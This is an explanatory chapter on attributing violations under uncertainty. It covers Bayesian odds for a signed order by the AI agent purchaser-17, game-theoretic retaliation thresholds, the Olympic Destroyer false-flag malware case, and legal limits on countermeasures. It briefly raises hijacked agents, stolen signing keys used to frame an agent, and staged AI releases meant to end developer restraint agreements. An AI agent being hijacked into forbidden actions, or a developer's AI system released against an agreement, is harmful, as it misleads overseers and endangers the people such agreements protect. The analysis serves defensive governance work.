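Observers usually have to respond to a violation without knowing for certain who is responsible. Suppose a marketplace finds a forbidden order signed with the key of purchaser-17, the agent from the timber examples. The agent may have placed the order, or an impostor may have stolen its key and used it. Before banning the agent's operator, the marketplace should estimate how likely each explanation is and decide how sure it needs to be.

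### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability in light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty, divided by its probability if someone staged the violation.

Suppose a guilty agent leaves a valid signature half the time, and an impostor obtains the key 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 50, meaning a valid signature is 50 times as likely if the agent is guilty as if an impostor staged the violation. If the probability of guilt was 10% before considering the signature, the signature raises the odds of guilt from 1 to 9 to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. If impostors obtain the key 20% of the time, the ratio is only 2.5 and the probability of guilt rises to about 22%.

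| Impostor obtains the key | Ratio for a valid signature | Guilt after a valid signature | Ratio for a missing signature | Guilt after a missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 50 | 85% | 0.51 | 5% |
| 20% of the time | 2.5 | 22% | 0.63 | 6% |

A missing signature is only weak evidence that the agent is innocent. Guilty agents leave the signature off half the time and impostors 99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for guilt is about 0.5. An observer who initially considered guilt and staging equally likely would still put the probability of guilt at about a third.

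Nobody knows exactly how often impostors obtain keys, so the marketplace should try several values. If 1% and 20% lead to different decisions, it needs more evidence than the signature. An independent mail gateway might have recorded the order leaving the operator's network. If this happens with 90% of genuine orders and 10% of staged ones, the record has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of guilt from 85% to 98%. But the marketplace can multiply this ratio by the signature's only if stealing the key doesn't make it easier to fake the record. A thief who broke into the operator's network to get the key could have sent the order from there too, so the record would add little.

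The example also leaves out hijacked agents, whose orders carry valid signatures too.

### How sure an observer needs to be

How sure a victim should be before retaliating depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives a simple rule. Let *y* be the benefit of hitting a guilty party, and let the extra loss from hitting an innocent one be 1. Retaliation then brings *y* if the target is guilty and *y* − 1 if it is innocent, so it is worthwhile when the probability of innocence is below *y*. If *y* is a quarter, the victim needs to be more than 75% sure of guilt. By that standard, the marketplace would ban purchaser-17's operator if it were 85% sure of guilt, but not if it were 22% sure.

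Treating one's own restraint as lifted can require much more certainty. If a mistaken release of a dangerous AI system would do 50 times as much harm as a justified one would do good, *y* is 0.02 and the threshold is 98%.

The rule includes only the observer's own losses. A marketplace that loses nothing by banning an innocent operator could therefore rationally act on very weak evidence, which is a good reason to penalize it for mistaken bans.

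### Responses change the odds

The odds of 1 to 9 aren't fixed, because the reward for staging a violation depends on how observers respond. If the marketplace announces that it will ban any operator whose agent's signature appears on a forbidden order, staging might become 99 times as likely as guilt. The probability of guilt given the same signature would then be about 34%. Guilty agents may also adapt. If they sign only a tenth of their violations because they know signatures will be used as evidence against them, the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 10, and the probability of guilt is about 53% even with the original odds.

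Baliga and colleagues modelled such adaptation for cyberattacks between states. At most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack. The defender sees a signal that may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker. It then decides whom to retaliate against. The attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and the defender always wants to retaliate if it is sure who attacked.

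In this model, when one attacker starts to attack more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. A defender who watches only its most obvious enemies therefore encourages the others to attack.

Better evidence can also weaken deterrence, as one of their examples shows. An alarm sounds in three quarters of cases with an attack and a quarter of cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 3. The only potential attacker would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if guilt is at least 50% likely. If the attacker never struck, every alarm would be false, so the defender would ignore them all and attacking would become worthwhile. If it always struck, the defender would retaliate after every alarm, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium,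 an alarm makes guilt exactly 50% likely. With a likelihood ratio of 3, this requires prior odds of 1 to 3, so the attacker strikes a quarter of the time.

Suppose investigators learn to recognise a mark that only this attacker leaves, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the mark follows only half of attacks, so its likelihood ratio falls to 2. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 2 before such an alarm, they are even after it, and the attacker now strikes a third of the time. Retaliation is certain after the mark is found, but the mark appears too rarely to deter an attack by itself.

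A valid signature could have the same effect. Once observers expect guilty agents to sign, they may excuse too many unsigned violations. But this depends on the mark being rare. In this example, a mark that appeared in more than a third of attacks would be enough to deter them. Some improvements always help in the model, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose culprit is clear.

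Baliga and colleagues also model an attacker that can imitate others. Other things being equal, the attacker prefers to imitate parties that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy, because observers readily believe evidence against them. An agent with a distinctive writing style is easy to identify and easy to copy, which puts its operator at risk of false blame. A signing key makes the agent easy to identify but much harder to copy.

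The imitator in this model only wants to escape punishment and gains nothing when someone else is punished. A rival who wants purchaser-17 banned has an extra reason to stage a violation, so the model probably understates the risk of framing.

### When a victim should blame anyone

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, asked when a victim should publicly blame a suspected attacker. They call an attacker vulnerable if blame would hurt it. A victim that isn't sure about this should blame the suspect if the probability *v* that the suspect is vulnerable satisfies

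*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

Here *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is the loss from blaming one that isn't vulnerable, and *n* is the loss from doing nothing. If *g* is 6, *C* is 10 and *n* is 2, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises *n* to 6, the threshold falls to 25%. An impostor can therefore make an accusation more likely by provoking public anger, without adding any evidence.

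Since *v* isn't the probability of guilt, a victim may know who attacked it and still stay silent. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which didn't immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to respond, and accusing Israel without responding would have made it look weak.

In the model, an outsider can also end a peace between two parties. If the victim of a third party's attack wrongly blames its neighbour, the neighbour may now gain by attacking the victim. An accident could have the same result. Edwards and colleagues expect peace to be more stable when both sides can attribute attacks well, because a side with poor attribution may strike first. But they leave out victims who blame a party they know to be innocent, so their results don't cover a developer that wants an excuse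 to abandon an agreement.

### Olympic Destroyer's planted clues

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware struck the Games' computers and shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the website where visitors printed their tickets. It also disabled the lifts at a nearby ski resort, according to Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Within days, researchers had found links to Chinese and North Korean hackers.

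Many of these clues were easy to copy. Cisco Talos, a security research team, noted that the malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt. Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea, had used the name evtchk.bat in an attack on a Bangladeshi bank. The malware also wiped only the beginning of large files, as Lazarus's did. Both details were public. Another company found that 18.5% of the code matched a Chinese group's tool, but that group had built its tool from Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download.

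The Rich header was a much stronger clue. Microsoft's programming tools leave this record in a finished program, listing the tools that produced its parts. Kaspersky, the antivirus company behind Securelist, found that the header exactly matched earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file it knew of. A coincidence was extremely unlikely, but an impostor with a sample of Lazarus's malware could have copied the header perfectly, so the match did little to show whether Lazarus was responsible or had been framed.

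Kaspersky's analysts exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the program, according to a separate technical article on Securelist. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's tools from 1998, but the program's start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version. When the analysts built nearly identical code with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. They also found another copy of the malware with a genuine header. That copy was timestamped after the attack had begun, so the attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

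The methods and motive didn't fit either. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of more than 30 characters that it never stored in the malware, whereas this malware contained the password "123". The North Korean leader's sister attended the ceremony, which made a North Korean attack on it unlikely.

Exposing the forgery largely cleared Lazarus but didn't identify the culprit. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers used some of the same services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, and asked whether someone was framing Sofacy too. Cisco Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that nobody could settle the matter without traditional intelligence sources.

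In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The indictment alleges that the hackers wrote the code to look like Lazarus's, according to Alston Privacy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed the GRU, with high confidence (Silicon UK, *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*). No court has tested the charges. But if South Korea had retaliated because of the exact match, it would have hit North Korea for an attack that South Korea's allies later attributed to Russia.

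### Legal standards for responding

International law puts the risk of a mistake on the state that responds. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation, such as suspending a trade agreement, taken to make another state stop a violation. Under Article 49 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the violation. In its commentary, the Commission adds that a state relying on its own assessment may itself be responsible for wrongful conduct if that assessment is incorrect. A state that took countermeasures against the wrong state because of a forged signature would therefore have a poor defense, even if it sincerely believed the signature was real.

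The articles limit the damage a mistaken attribution can do, though they don't set a required probability of guilt. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must as far as possible allow both sides to resume their obligations later. Except in urgent cases, a state must first ask the accused state to comply, announce its plans and offer to negotiate.

Belligerent reprisals, which are normally illegal acts of war that a state commits to make an enemy obey the law, face stricter conditions. In its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, the International Committee of the Red Cross lists these for the few reprisals that remain lawful:

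- they respond to a serious violation and aim to make the enemy comply
- no other lawful measure would work
- they are proportionate to the violation
- the highest level of government makes the decision
- they stop as soon as the enemy complies.

The fourth condition rules out a system that retaliates automatically when it detects a valid signature. The Geneva Conventions also ban reprisals against prisoners of war, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands, whatever the enemy has done.

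A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that accusations against states over wrongful cyber operations should be substantiated. The group also noted that tracing an operation to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Its report isn't binding, and Britain and the United States maintain that no law requires them to publish their evidence.

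Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach can justify suspending or ending a treaty, but the injured state must normally give notice and wait at least three months. This wait would give the accused party time to produce its logs.

These rules bind states. If the marketplace wrongly bans purchaser-17's operator, the dispute will mostly turn on their contract, which could set similar conditions.

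### Choosing a response policy

Waiting for independent confirmation makes most sense when the violation is over and the harm isn't growing. In 1998, American investigators attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A hasty accusation can also help the real culprit later. Cisco Talos warns that the culprit can point to the mistake when denying involvement.

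But waiting for confirmation weakens deterrence. Suppose a violation is worth £50,000 to an operator and the penalty is £100,000. If observers punish 80% of violations, the expected penalty is £80,000, which is more than the operator gains. If they wait for confirmation and get it only 40% of the time, the expected penalty falls to £40,000 and cheating becomes profitable. Confirmation may also never come, as with the suspected drones at Copenhagen Airport. The marketplace could set a date for deciding on whatever evidence it has, although a guilty operator might then stall until that date.

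Scaling the response to certainty lets observers act sooner and usually reduces the harm from mistakes. The marketplace might ask for an explanation at 22% certainty, suspend purchaser-17 at 85% and ban its operator at 98%. But according to Baliga and colleagues, adding a weaker penalty can undermine deterrence, because a defender with doubts may choose it when it would otherwise have used the stronger one. Small penalties for weak evidence also reward impostors who can create only a little suspicion.

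A defender does better to commit in advance to responding strongly when the evidence is clear and not at all when it is weak. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a defender without such a commitment retaliates half the time after either a strong or a weaker signal. With a commitment, it does best to retaliate three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weaker one. Fewer attackers then strike, so a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms. The same three researchers recommend this policy to the US government in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019). The drawback is that an attacker skilled enough to leave only weak evidence escapes retaliation.

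Some responses are reversible, and others don't require identifying a culprit. The marketplace can hold a disputed payment and release it later. It can also require deposits for all large orders, much as RubyGems closed registration to every newcomer without knowing who had flooded it. Deposits reduce what an attacker can gain. Edwards and colleagues consider this one of only two effective ways to deter attacks; the other is making it worse to be blamed. But honest buyers must pay the deposits too, and the culprit escapes any further penalty. Even a reversible suspension may give a rival what it wants by keeping purchaser-17 out of an important auction.

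Referring the dispute to a neutral body means that a victim with a grievance doesn't decide who was responsible. Such a body can also examine evidence that neither side will show the other. This can help with public opinion, since a false flag may be intended to undermine public confidence in attribution and so reduce political will to respond, according to The Cipher Brief. The main drawback is delay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the team's first report, in April 2020, covered attacks from March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. A marketplace and an operator could agree on an arbitrator and a deadline in their contract, but rival governments may never agree on an arbitrator.

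The most effective way to remove the incentive to stage a violation is to adopt constraints that don't lapse when someone else breaks them. Under the earlier agreement between two AI developers, which lets each release if the other does, an impostor can free both by staging a release. If each developer instead promises to hold back regardless, with a fine for any breach, an impostor can at most cause a mistaken fine. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, one party's breach of a humanitarian treaty doesn't end the treaty's protections for people.

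Unconditional restraint, where a developer keeps complying even after a rival is accused of a violation, is easiest to defend when a second violation would make things worse for everyone. Releasing another dangerous system doesn't undo the first release, even if the accusation was correct. The objection is that a developer might refuse to keep complying while a rival pulls ahead, and that the rival has less to fear from cheating. A large enough fine could restore some deterrence, but it would also give others more reason to frame a developer for a violation.

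### Whether trusted proof makes forgery worse

A stolen key does more damage once observers trust signatures, but whether agents are worse off overall depends on how often impostors succeed. Suppose that before agents had keys, anyone could copy an agent's name and observers believed it 20% of the time, so each attempt to frame an agent had a 20% chance of working. If impostors can produce a valid signature in only 1% of attempts once agents have keys, and observers believe signatures 90% of the time, an attempt works 0.9% of the time. Keys would make framing more likely to succeed only if impostors could obtain them in more than about 22% of attempts.

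The worry grows if observers also punish more harshly because they trust the proof. If they replace a short suspension with a ban that harms the operator ten times as much, the break-even point falls from 22% to about 2%. The comparison also assumes that observers stop acting on unsigned evidence. If they still sometimes trust an unsigned name, impostors without a key can keep impersonating agents as before.

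A 90% belief in guilt may be reasonable when the potential forgers are ordinary criminals, who rarely manage to steal a key. It would be a mistake when the potential forger is an intelligence agency that succeeds 20% of the time, since the probability of guilt in the opening example was only 22% with such an adversary. Even if the signature scheme has no flaw, an observer can make this mistake by applying trust built up in routine commercial disputes to a dispute between states.
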